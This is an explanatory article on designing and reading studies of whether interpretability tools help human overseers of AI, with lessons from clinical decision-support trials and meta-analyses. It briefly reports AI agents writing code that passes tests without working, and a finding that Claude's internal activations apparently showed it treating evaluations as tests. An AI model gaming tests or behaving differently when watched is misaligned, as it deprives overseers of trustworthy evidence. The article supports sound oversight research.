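# Do interpretability tools improve human overseers' decisions about AI? How to design and read the studies, with lessons from clinical trials

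## What overseers decide, what the tools show and why medicine is a useful comparison

An overseer of an AI system is anyone who must decide whether to accept, correct, block or investigate what the system does. Interpretability tools are meant to help with that decision by giving the overseer an explanation of why or how the model produced its output. An overseer who knows more about how a model reached an answer might be expected to judge the answer better. Researchers can test that assumption much as they test a medical treatment, by giving explanations to some overseers, withholding them from others and comparing the decisions.

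Overseers most often face three kinds of decisions. They may have to accept or reject an answer, as a radiologist does when an AI tool marks a suspected bleed on a head scan. They may have to allow or refuse an action, as a developer does when a coding agent (a program that plans and carries out software work by itself) asks permission to delete a folder. Or they may have to decide before a model's release whether it has a hidden fault, such as a goal that its makers never intended and that ordinary conversations do not reveal.

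Overseers usually have little time to check an AI's work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check them all anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They asked for, among other things, some insight into what the AI was good at and how it decided.

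Overseeing an agent takes more work because the overseer has to judge what the agent did as well as what it delivered. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Agent-written code was hard to review, so some developers took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, even though agents sometimes write code that passes its tests and still does not work.

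*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, an explanation improves oversight only if it leads to better decisions, even if overseers like it or it describes the model correctly. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) quantifies this as the behavioural value of an explanation, which is people's average decision accuracy with the explanation minus their average accuracy without it.

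### The kinds of tool

Many experiments use an AI that sorts cases into categories. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools such experiments and distinguishes three types of explanation. Suppose an AI recommends refusing a loan. A feature attribution marks the parts of the input that most influenced the output, such as a low income and two missed payments; for an image, it is often a heat map. An example-based explanation shows the loan officer similar applications that led to the same result. A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the AI would have recommended approval if the applicant had owed €3,000 less.

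Some models are simple enough to understand directly. In a linear model, for example, the loan officer can read off the weight of each input. Much more complex models need a separate "post-hoc" procedure to explain them, and that procedure can describe the model incorrectly. The overseer may then see a sound recommendation with a misleading explanation, or the reverse.

Language models also produce written reasoning before they answer and after-the-fact justifications when someone asks why they gave an answer. Neither necessarily matches the computation that produced the answer. The justification is weaker evidence because text written after an answer cannot have influenced it.

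Other tools analyze activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes between reading its input and writing its output. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The entries have no labels until researchers inspect them and add some. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a label that does well on one set of texts may fail on another.

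An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model playing Taboo, which has to lead a user to guess the word "tree" without using it. The oracle recovers both the secret word and the aim of the game from the model's activations.

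A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a short English text *z*, and a second model, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that text alone. The two models are trained to make the rebuilt activation closely match the original. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as the average of 1 − cos(AR(*z*), *h*), where AR(*z*) is the rebuilt activation and the cosine equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

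This score does not measure whether the sentences in *z* are true. The AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). One explanation in that paper mentions a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text the model had read. An overseer can catch this kind of error by looking at the text. A false statement about the model's internal reasoning is harder to catch, so Anthropic's researchers read the explanations for general themes and look for confirmation by other methods before they fully trust a finding. They also point out that only trained researchers can interpret the output of a sparse autoencoder, whereas anyone can read a paragraph of English. More people could therefore act as overseers, but they would not be able to spot a false sentence by how smoothly it reads.

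### Clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, a warning or a reminder about a particular patient. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, includes examples such as software that warns that a patient with asthma should not receive a certain kind of beta-blocker, and software that lists treatments for an irregular heartbeat in order of priority. Clinical decision support resembles AI oversight in the ways that matter most for a study. Software supplies information, and a person makes the decision, is responsible for it and is free to ignore the software. The benefit therefore depends on what the person does with the information, and even correct advice can fail to help anyone.

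Medical researchers have long measured whether decision support software improves care. Haynes and Wilczynski (2010), in *Effects of computerized clinical decision support systems on practitioner performance*, argued that such software needs rigorous evaluation before it spreads through clinical practice, like any other intervention meant to improve care. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled randomised trials and quasi-randomised ones, which assign people by a rule such as alternate dates. Their review covered 108 studies and 1,203,053 participants, according to a summary by the British NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service (SPS). Haag had 27 articles to pool on AI explanations. Most of the systems in the medical review brought small to moderate improvements in clinicians' care, and where studies also reported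 clinical endpoints, the changes in those were small.

The clinical literature also describes habits that AI overseers may well share, including automation bias (the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it) and alert fatigue (the decline in attention as warnings multiply).

### Where the comparison is weak

A clinician judging a patient can consult the software, but can also examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. An overseer often judges the AI itself, and much of the available evidence comes from that AI: its answers, its written reasoning, or the text of a natural-language autoencoder, whose two halves start out as copies of the model under inspection. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital where both situations occur. A radiologist reads head scans with the help of an AI tool, while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a safety officer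 monitors the tool for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy. Trials of clinical decision support are good evidence about the radiologist reading scans, but much weaker evidence about the auditor and the safety officer.

Serious AI faults are also rarer than most diagnoses, and harder to confirm. Emergency departments see enough head bleeds for a trial to collect a useful number, and a later scan or operation usually shows whether the diagnosis was right. If one agent action in 10,000 is seriously harmful, overseers who review 10,000 real actions will see only one on average. And if an auditor concludes that a model has a hidden goal, there is normally no later test to confirm it. Researchers get around this with auditing games, in which they plant the fault themselves, but these games only measure how well people find planted faults.

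An AI system may also behave differently when someone is watching, whereas a bleed on a scan is the same size whether or not a trial is under way. Anthropic applied natural-language autoencoders to its own model, Claude, during a test of whether it would take destructive actions while writing code. In 16% of cases, the tool's explanations contained signs that Claude was treating the situation as a test, although it never said so in writing. The figure was 26% on a common coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. The tool can be wrong, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between tests and real use is wide. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, overseers in an experiment will see fewer faults than overseers at work, and perhaps different ones.

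AI oversight is easier to study than medical care in one respect. A researcher can restart a model from exactly the same point and have a hundred overseers handle the same situation one after another, which is impossible with a patient.

### Two legal rules

The EU has legislated before this evidence is available. Article 14 of its AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists as including systems in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand their capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output correctly, override them and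 stop them. The article gives "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account when interpreting output, but it does not require any particular tool or proof that overseers who have one decide better.

The duty also does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The legislators said they amended the Act partly because the technical standards for showing compliance were late.

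The American rule lifts a burden instead of imposing one. The 21st Century Cures Act, which FDA dates to 13 December 2016, took some clinical decision support out of the legal category of medical device. The exemption has four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
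- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional;
- its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them.

The head-scan tool would fail the first of these conditions. FDA explains them in non-binding guidance of 29 January 2026, which replaced a version of 6 January. For the last condition, the agency recommends a plain-language account of the software's data, general method and validation results. The guidance excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The same doubt surely applies to a developer who has a few seconds to approve an agent's action.

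Both rules assume that a competent person with the right information will use it well. FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability testing, but the clinical studies it wants them to describe are those that validate the algorithm. A developer could follow the guidance closely without learning whether clinicians catch bad recommendations when they review the basis for them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* identifies a similar need in Europe for empirical evaluation of whether oversight works.

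### The statistics of a trial

The most reliable evaluation of this kind is a randomised trial, and almost all reports of such trials use the same few statistical terms. Suppose 400 developers each review one agent action that would delete the wrong database.

Randomisation means assigning people to groups by chance. Here, a computer picks 200 of the developers at random to see an explanation next to the agent's request. The other 200 see only the request. They are the control group, which is the group that doesn't get what is being tested. Any difference in skill or caution between the two groups is then due to luck.

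A percentage-point difference is one percentage minus another. If 120 of the 200 developers with an explanation (60%) block the deletion and 100 of the 200 without one (50%) do, the difference is 10 percentage points. A press release might call the same result a 20% improvement, because 60 is a fifth more than 50.

A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a result. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, calculated by a method whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the developers, the interval runs from about 0.3 to 19.7 percentage points, so the true benefit could be almost nothing or twice what the study found. With only 100 developers in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −4 to 24, and readers could no longer rule out that explanations do harm.

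Studies often score people on different scales, and the standardised mean difference makes their results comparable. It is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If overseers with explanations average 74 points, those without average 72, and the standard deviation is 10, the standardised mean difference is 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, the average overseer with explanations does better than about 58% of those without.

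Heterogeneity is disagreement between studies beyond what chance would produce, and I² expresses it as a share of all the variation between their results. Q is the sum of each study's squared distance from the pooled average, with more weight for more precise studies. If all *k* studies were measuring the same true effect, Q would be about *k* − 1, so I² = (Q − (*k* − 1)) / Q, or zero where that is negative. Ten studies with a Q of 36 have an I² of 75%. When I² is that high, the average may not describe any actual situation. For example, a tool could help novices and hinder experts, and a pooled figure near zero would hide both effects. Kwan and colleagues had reason to expect heterogeneity among trials from such varied clinical settings, and examining it was one of their review's two aims.

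## Choosing the comparison group and the size of effect to expect

To measure the effect of an AI's explanation, a researcher needs a comparison group that sees the same AI's output on the same cases without the explanation. Trial designers call each study group an arm, so this one is the AI-only arm. Giving the comparison group no help is simpler, but if people with the AI and its explanation then decide better than people on their own, most of the improvement may come from the AI.

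A three-arm experiment with both kinds of control group can separate the benefit of the AI from the benefit of the explanation. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues had 300 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each classify 50 people from short descriptions. Half judged from census data whether a person had a high income, and the other half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In each half, 50 participants worked without an AI, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a rule that explained it. The rule listed a few facts about the person that were enough on their own to determine the AI's prediction.

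Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, later collected the average accuracy of each group:

| Task | No AI | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Reoffending | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.0% |

The AI was right on about 84% of the income cases and 69% of the reoffending cases. Without a group shown only the AI's prediction, the researchers would have seen a nine-point improvement on the income task and might have credited the explanations. The prediction alone accounted for six of those points, and the other three could easily be chance. Alufaisan and colleagues call the conclusion that explanations had improved decisions "reasonable but flawed". On the reoffending task, they found no statistically clear difference between any of the groups.

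Several members of that team have since repeated the test with written explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed 320 people predictions about incomes or students' grades from GPT-4o, a now outdated OpenAI model. People saw the predictions either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The four groups did not clearly differ in accuracy, but explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

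This second experiment had no unaided group and didn't need one to measure the effect of the explanations. An unaided group is still worth having if the budget allows, because it shows whether the AI's advice helped at all. A researcher who can afford only two arms should keep the AI-only arm as the comparison group.

### Cheaper aids and equal time

Researchers disagree about what "AI alone" includes. In some of the experiments that Haag pooled, the AI-only group saw just a prediction, and in others it also saw how confident the AI was. But Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation. The choice matters because a tool that beats a bare prediction may be no better than a confidence score, which takes very little effort to display or read. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations were no better than confidence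 scores. A designer who suspects the same of a tool can add a group that sees the AI's output with a confidence score.

An explanation also takes time to read, and extra time with a case may help by itself. On the income task, Alufaisan and colleagues found that slower participants were more accurate, by about one percentage point for each extra second per case. They found no such link on the reoffending task, and careful people may simply be both slower and more accurate. Still, a fair comparison has to account for time. Marusich and colleagues showed their explanations word by word and didn't let participants answer until the last word appeared. This encouraged people to read, but it also kept them on each case longer than the AI-only group. If accuracy had gone up, either the explanation or the delay could have been the cause. It would be fairer to give both groups the same time per case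 and let the AI-only group spend it on something useful, such as reading the original documents.

Organisations can also do without explanations by collecting human and AI judgements independently and then combining them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this method with 16 versions of explained AI advice, using 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. The combined judgements were more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. In a study of expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve on plain AI advice, while combining judgements raised accuracy by three percentage points. The method did worse in a study of fake hotel reviews, where people on their own were right only 51% of the time and so had almost nothing to contribute.

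Some researchers need fewer participants because they use each person as their own control. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered once after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right, and the difference between these changes was well within chance. This design removes differences in skill between groups, but people may stick to their first answer or carry what they learned under one condition into the next. Because of such carry-over, Haag excluded experiments that exposed the same people to several kinds of support.

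### How much explanations add on average

Haag made both comparisons in a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies. Haag kept 27 articles and discarded 82 reports that had no control group and so could not be used for either comparison. All the experiments in the 27 articles scored people on whether they classified cases correctly.

AI advice with an explanation improved performance by a standardised mean difference of 0.52 compared with no support (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants) and by 0.09 compared with AI advice alone (0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). So most of the benefit over no support came from the advice itself.

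A difference of 0.09 standard deviations is very small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation does better than about 54% of people without one, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.9 percentage points, so 0.09 is about one percentage point, or one more correct decision in every 100, and 0.52 is almost six points. The conversion depends on the experiment. The standard deviations that Schemmer and colleagues list range from under 5 points to over 17, so 0.09 could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.5 points.

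One more correct decision in 100 can still be worthwhile. A bank that makes 100,000 loan decisions a year would get 1,000 more right. But a developer who has to read a paragraph before each of 100 approvals, and makes one better decision as a result, may well feel that the time was wasted. Alufaisan and colleagues chose the sample for their three-arm experiment to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed one of 0.09.

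Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is the risk that flaws in how researchers ran or reported it distorted the result. Common problems were reports that didn't describe how participants were assigned to groups, researchers who excluded people after assignment, and results with no published plan behind them. The more serious the risk, the more explanations seemed to add to AI advice:

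| Risk of bias | Studies with this rating | Effect of explanations over AI alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 4 | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The study counts cover the whole meta-analysis, and some of these studies contributed only to the comparison with no support. Haag reports the middle effect as statistically significant, but its interval includes zero, so that row needs some caution. The trend across the three rows is unlikely to be chance, although it depends heavily on a few high-risk studies. Without those, the pooled effect falls to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15), and it is no longer clear that explanations help at all. Haag also rated risk fairly leniently, counting a study as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a published plan.

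The comparison with no support had no such trend. Studies at low risk of bias found an effect of 0.62, and those with some concerns found 0.37. Bias is less likely to change the conclusion when the true effect is large. A flaw that adds 0.1 to every result matters little when the true effect is 0.5, but it can produce the entire measured effect when the true effect is close to zero.

The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Compared with AI alone, feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, example-based explanations 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Only the effect of feature attributions was statistically clear, but this doesn't show that they work and the others don't. The three confidence intervals overlap widely, and Haag tested for a difference between the types and found none. Haag suspects that the fit between explanation and task matters more than the type, which is plausible,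 but the meta-analysis did not test it.

Four years earlier, Schemmer and colleagues had found only nine articles to pool. Their results were similar to Haag's: 0.59 compared with no help, and 0.07 compared with AI help without explanations. The interval for the second figure, −0.15 to 0.30, included zero, so they reported no effect of explanations. Haag's estimate is only slightly larger, but it is more precise because it draws on almost eight times as many participants.

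Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of another, similar study would probably fall. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so a new explanation could do substantial harm or good, even though the average effect is close to zero. Some of that spread comes from very small groups. The best result, 1.36, came from comparing 15 people with 8. The worst, −0.55, came from the reoffending task of Alufaisan and colleagues, whose own analysis had found no clear difference there. The results in Haag's larger collection are more consistent, with an I² of 50%. Removing five unusual results out of 68 lowered the I² to 15% and barely changed the average, from 0.09 to 0.10.

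The average may be so small partly because explanations make people more willing to accept AI output in general. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants successfully overrode incorrect advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. If these rates stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, explanations would add about three percentage points of accuracy with an AI that is right 80% of the time, and about one with an AI that is right half the time. Even a comparison with AI alone can therefore show a benefit when explanations have only made people agree with the AI more often, and the size of that benefit depends on how many wrong answers the researchers include.

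### When the AI could decide alone

If an organisation could let the AI decide alone, a person with an AI has to do better than the AI by itself. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared human-AI teams in 106 experiments with either the human alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The teams did worse, by a standardised mean difference of 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39), although they did better than humans alone by 0.64. Alufaisan and colleagues had earlier found that only 14 of their 200 participants with AI advice were more accurate than the AI that advised them.

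Neither explanations nor confidence scores clearly changed the result. The finding on explanations is weaker evidence than Haag's comparison with AI alone, because teams with and without explanations often came from different experiments with different tasks. The result did depend on whether humans or the AI performed better alone. Teams outperformed both by 0.46 when humans were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

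Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks that another group of researchers ran with the same design. In one, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In another, classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. A study of oversight should therefore measure how well its participants and its AI each do alone, so that readers can tell which of these situations applies. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they stop the one disastrous action in 10,000.

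In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same experiments with a different explanation in mind, that participants may never have had a chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition in which people found out the right answers. Teams with explanations but no such feedback did 0.31 worse than the better partner alone. Teams with both did 0.30 better, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

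This is promising, but none of the studies varied feedback at random, so something else about these tasks could explain the difference. It also fits poorly with the two experiments described above, by Alufaisan and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues. Participants in both learned after every case whether they had been right, yet explanations still had no clear benefit beyond that of the AI's predictions alone. An experiment could settle this by randomly giving explanations to half of the participants and, independently, feedback to half. Until then, designers should be careful with feedback. Overseers at work often learn much later, or never, whether an approval was a mistake, so a study that gives immediate feedback may make a tool look more useful than it will be.

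### What clinical trials found

Trials of clinical decision support were larger than these experiments and took place in real care. Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 trials with 10,790 clinicians and other providers. On average, the software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so a typical system would raise the figure to about 45%. When the reviewers counted only the best result from each trial, the average improvement rose to 8.5 points.

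Patients' health changed much less than clinicians' delivery of recommended care. In the 30 trials that reported clinical endpoints as percentages, such as the share of patients who reached a target blood pressure, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. The middle half of these results ranged from −0.7 to 1.9.

The control groups in this review received usual care, and the reviewers excluded trials that compared one system with another. The 5.8 points therefore correspond to Haag's comparison with no support, and don't measure what an explanation adds to advice. The review also excluded specialised diagnostic software, such as tools that read medical images. Most of the remaining systems gave reminders and warnings, which is quite different from classifying scans with AI. However, Kwan and colleagues expected AI tools to face the same limit, because these tools also depend on a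 clinician to act on their output.

The results varied widely (I² = 76%). A quarter of the trials reported improvements of 10 points or more, and one reported 62 points. Kwan and colleagues acknowledge that results this different should not normally be pooled. They pooled them to make the point that, after more than 100 trials, the literature gives little guidance on when such software is worthwhile.

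The reviewers did find some features associated with larger effects. Systems that required clinicians to give a reason for declining the advice achieved improvements 4.8 points larger than systems that didn't, although the interval ran from 0.1 to 9.6. Systems that let clinicians carry out the recommended action on the spot achieved improvements 4.4 points larger. Trials with fewer patients than the median reported improvements 3.7 points larger than the others, which is a warning, because there is no obvious reason for software to work better in a small trial. The largest difference was in children's care, at 14.7 points. When the reviewers put the strongest predictors into one statistical model, only children's care and a low starting level of recommended care remained, and even these explained almost none of the variation between trials.

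An earlier analysis, *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013), looked for such features differently, by sorting 162 randomised trials into successes and failures. Roughly, a trial succeeded if it found a statistically significant improvement in its main result, however small. By that standard, 58% of the trials succeeded.

Roshanov and colleagues reported their findings as odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio is the odds with a feature divided by the odds without it. For trials run by the software's own developers, the ratio was 4.35. At that ratio, if outside evaluators found a benefit 40% of the time, developers would find one about 74% of the time. The researchers suggest that developers may publish fewer failures or overstate their successes,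 but that they also know best how to use their system and how to design a trial that shows what it can do. The same doubt applies when a company tests its own interpretability tool, and the obvious remedy is for an independent group to repeat the study.

For systems that required a reason for overriding advice, the odds ratio was 11.23, but this estimate is extremely uncertain, with an interval from 1.98 to 63.72. Kwan and colleagues later linked the same feature to larger effects. This agreement is encouraging, but the two reviews probably share many trials, so they do not fully confirm each other.

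The feature can also be dangerous. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert against prescribing a certain antibiotic with warfarin, a blood thinner. To override it, prescribers had to enter a specific diagnosis or contact the pharmacist. Prescribers in the alert group dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% in a control group whose prescribers got a phone call from a pharmacist instead. But the researchers stopped the trial because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A tool that makes overseers block more agent actions could fail in the same way if many of those actions were legitimate.

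Earlier research had linked success to two other features of the software, giving advice automatically and giving it at the moment of decision. Roshanov and colleagues found no clear link between either feature and success. They point out that one influential analysis had tested 15 features on 71 comparisons, only 23 of which were failures, and that so few failures can easily produce spurious associations. They also found that systems inside the electronic patient record were less likely to succeed (odds ratio 0.37), possibly because each message competed with so many others. Kwan and colleagues included only systems of this kind, so their estimate of 5.8 points may understate the effect of standalone software.

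Newer syntheses mostly cover narrower fields, such as prescribing (Taheri Moghadam, Sadoughi and colleagues, 2021, *The effects of clinical decision support system for prescribing medication*), care around operations (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Outcomes of clinical decision support systems in real-world perioperative care*), and pregnancy and birth (Cockburn, Osborne and colleagues, 2024, *Clinical decision support systems for maternity care*). Even in a field as narrow as prescribing in primary care, most attempts to summarise the trials failed because the studies differed too much, according to *Computerized clinical decision support systems for prescribing in primary care* (Acosta-García, Ferrer-López and colleagues, 2022).

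One possible reason for weak results is that clinicians don't use the software. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) reviewed trials to check this in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, because nobody had studied it systematically. A broader update may follow from Aksu, Gashi and colleagues (2026), whose *Effectiveness of Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* is the plan for a review of randomised trials of software that applies clinical guidelines.

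### What size of effect to plan for

Comparing the 5.8 percentage points from medicine with Haag's 0.52 does not show which kind of software helps more. Haag's figure is a standardised mean difference, which, unlike a difference in percentage points, depends on how much individual scores vary. A researcher can change that variation without changing the benefit.

The same improvement in accuracy can produce different standardised mean differences, depending on how many cases each overseer judges. Suppose every overseer has a 65% chance of judging any case correctly, and a tool raises that chance by six percentage points. If each overseer judges 50 cases, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so the standardised mean difference is about 0.9. If each judges only 10 cases, the standard deviation is 15.1 points and the standardised mean difference is about 0.4. Researchers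 should therefore report each group's accuracy as a percentage together with its standard deviation, so that readers can use either scale.

A standardised mean difference of 0.05 to 0.1 is a sensible starting assumption for the effect of adding an explanation to AI advice. On tasks like those of Alufaisan and colleagues, that is between 0.5 and 1 percentage point of accuracy, and detecting it takes far more participants than most experiments have had. Haag pooled no studies of tools that read a model's activations, so such a tool might do better. But a designer who plans for a much larger effect needs a reason specific to the tool, such as results from a pilot study with an AI-only arm.

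Designers should also expect their result to differ from the average and from other teams' results. A tool that helps loan officers may not help developers, who do a different task with a different AI, so one good trial is not enough to justify using it everywhere. Past trials are a poor guide to which features will affect the result, because nearly all the evidence on them comes from comparing one study with another. A designer who believes overseers should have to give a reason before overriding the AI can test this directly by requiring it of a randomly chosen half of them.

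## Choosing what to measure: surrogate and outcome endpoints

An endpoint is the measurement that researchers use to judge whether a treatment worked. An outcome endpoint is a result that matters in itself, such as a death avoided or a harmful AI action stopped. A surrogate endpoint is measured in place of the outcome because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. Nearly all experiments on AI explanations use surrogates, most often the share of test cases that people judge correctly. A loan officer who scores higher on old applications in such an experiment may also approve fewer bad loans at work, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

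Results on surrogate and outcome endpoints can differ greatly. In the trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled, decision support raised the share of patients who received recommended care by 5.8 percentage points but improved clinical endpoints by only 0.3 points.

### Prentice's criterion and the CAST trial

The statistician Ross Prentice set out the standard test of a surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Call the treatment *Z*, the surrogate *S* and the outcome *T*. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it has to satisfy this equation:

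P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

The left side is the probability of the outcome given both the surrogate and the treatment, and the right side is the probability given the surrogate alone. If the two are equal, a researcher who knows the surrogate can't predict the outcome any better by also knowing the treatment. This means the treatment's whole effect on the outcome passes through the surrogate.

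Suppose the surrogate is whether a developer catches a planted fault in a test session, and the outcome is whether that developer approves a harmful agent action in the following year. Of the developers who catch the fault, 2% later approve a harmful action, compared with 10% of those who miss it. Without an explanation tool, half of the developers catch the fault, so 6% of all developers approve a harmful action. With the tool, 70% catch it. If Prentice's criterion holds, the share who approve a harmful action falls to 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%.

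But perhaps developers at work read the explanations instead of running their own checks, and this adds three percentage points to everyone's risk. The share is then 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 13% = 7.4%, so the tool has improved the surrogate but made the outcome worse. Developers who catch the planted fault still do better than those who miss it, with or without the tool, so researchers could not have detected the problem by checking that the surrogate and outcome were strongly correlated.

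Something similar happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The researchers first gave candidates a drug and randomised only those whose extra beats it suppressed, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone who entered the comparison. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Rhythm disturbances killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The drugs probably caused dangerous rhythms of their own, which a count of extra beats did not capture.

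Researchers can check Prentice's criterion only in a trial that measures both the surrogate and the outcome. Even then, a surrogate that passes for one treatment may fail for another, which may have side effects that the first did not.

### Kidney alerts

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. It affects about 15% of hospital patients, usually without symptoms, and doctors often miss it, so an automatic warning seems likely to help. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested one on 6,030 patients in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven system (*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*). For a randomly chosen half of the patients, prescribers who opened the patient's record saw a pop-up showing the injury and offering suggested tests.

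The alerts changed care slightly. More patients with alerts received intravenous fluids within a day (38.4%, against 34.8% without alerts), and more had the injury entered in their list of problems (70.0% against 63.0%). The outcome endpoint, worsening injury, dialysis or death within 14 days, occurred in 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without. The relative risk, which is one group's risk divided by the other's, was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

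In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without (relative risk 1.82, interval 1.22 to 2.72). The four teaching hospitals had no such increase. The difference could be due to chance, because the two non-teaching hospitals had only 765 patients between them, and although the researchers had planned to compare hospitals, they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. However, the death rate without alerts was the same as in those two hospitals two years before the trial, so the difference was not simply due to an unusually low death rate in the control group.

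Wilson and colleagues examined the fluids, the drugs, the specialist consultations and the number of other alerts, but none of these explained the deaths. They regard the finding as a hypothesis for further research. It is still troubling, because the trial's measures of care showed no sign of harm. The researchers had not needed patients' consent because an alert was judged unlikely to affect anyone's welfare.

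One criticism of that alert is that it identified a problem but did not recommend a response. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested alerts that urged prescribers to stop three classes of drugs that may harm the kidneys. Among 5,060 patients, prescribers stopped at least one such drug within a day for 61.1% of those with alerts and 55.9% of those without. The combined outcome occurred in 23.1% of patients with alerts and 25.3% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance (relative risk 0.92, interval 0.83 to 1.01).

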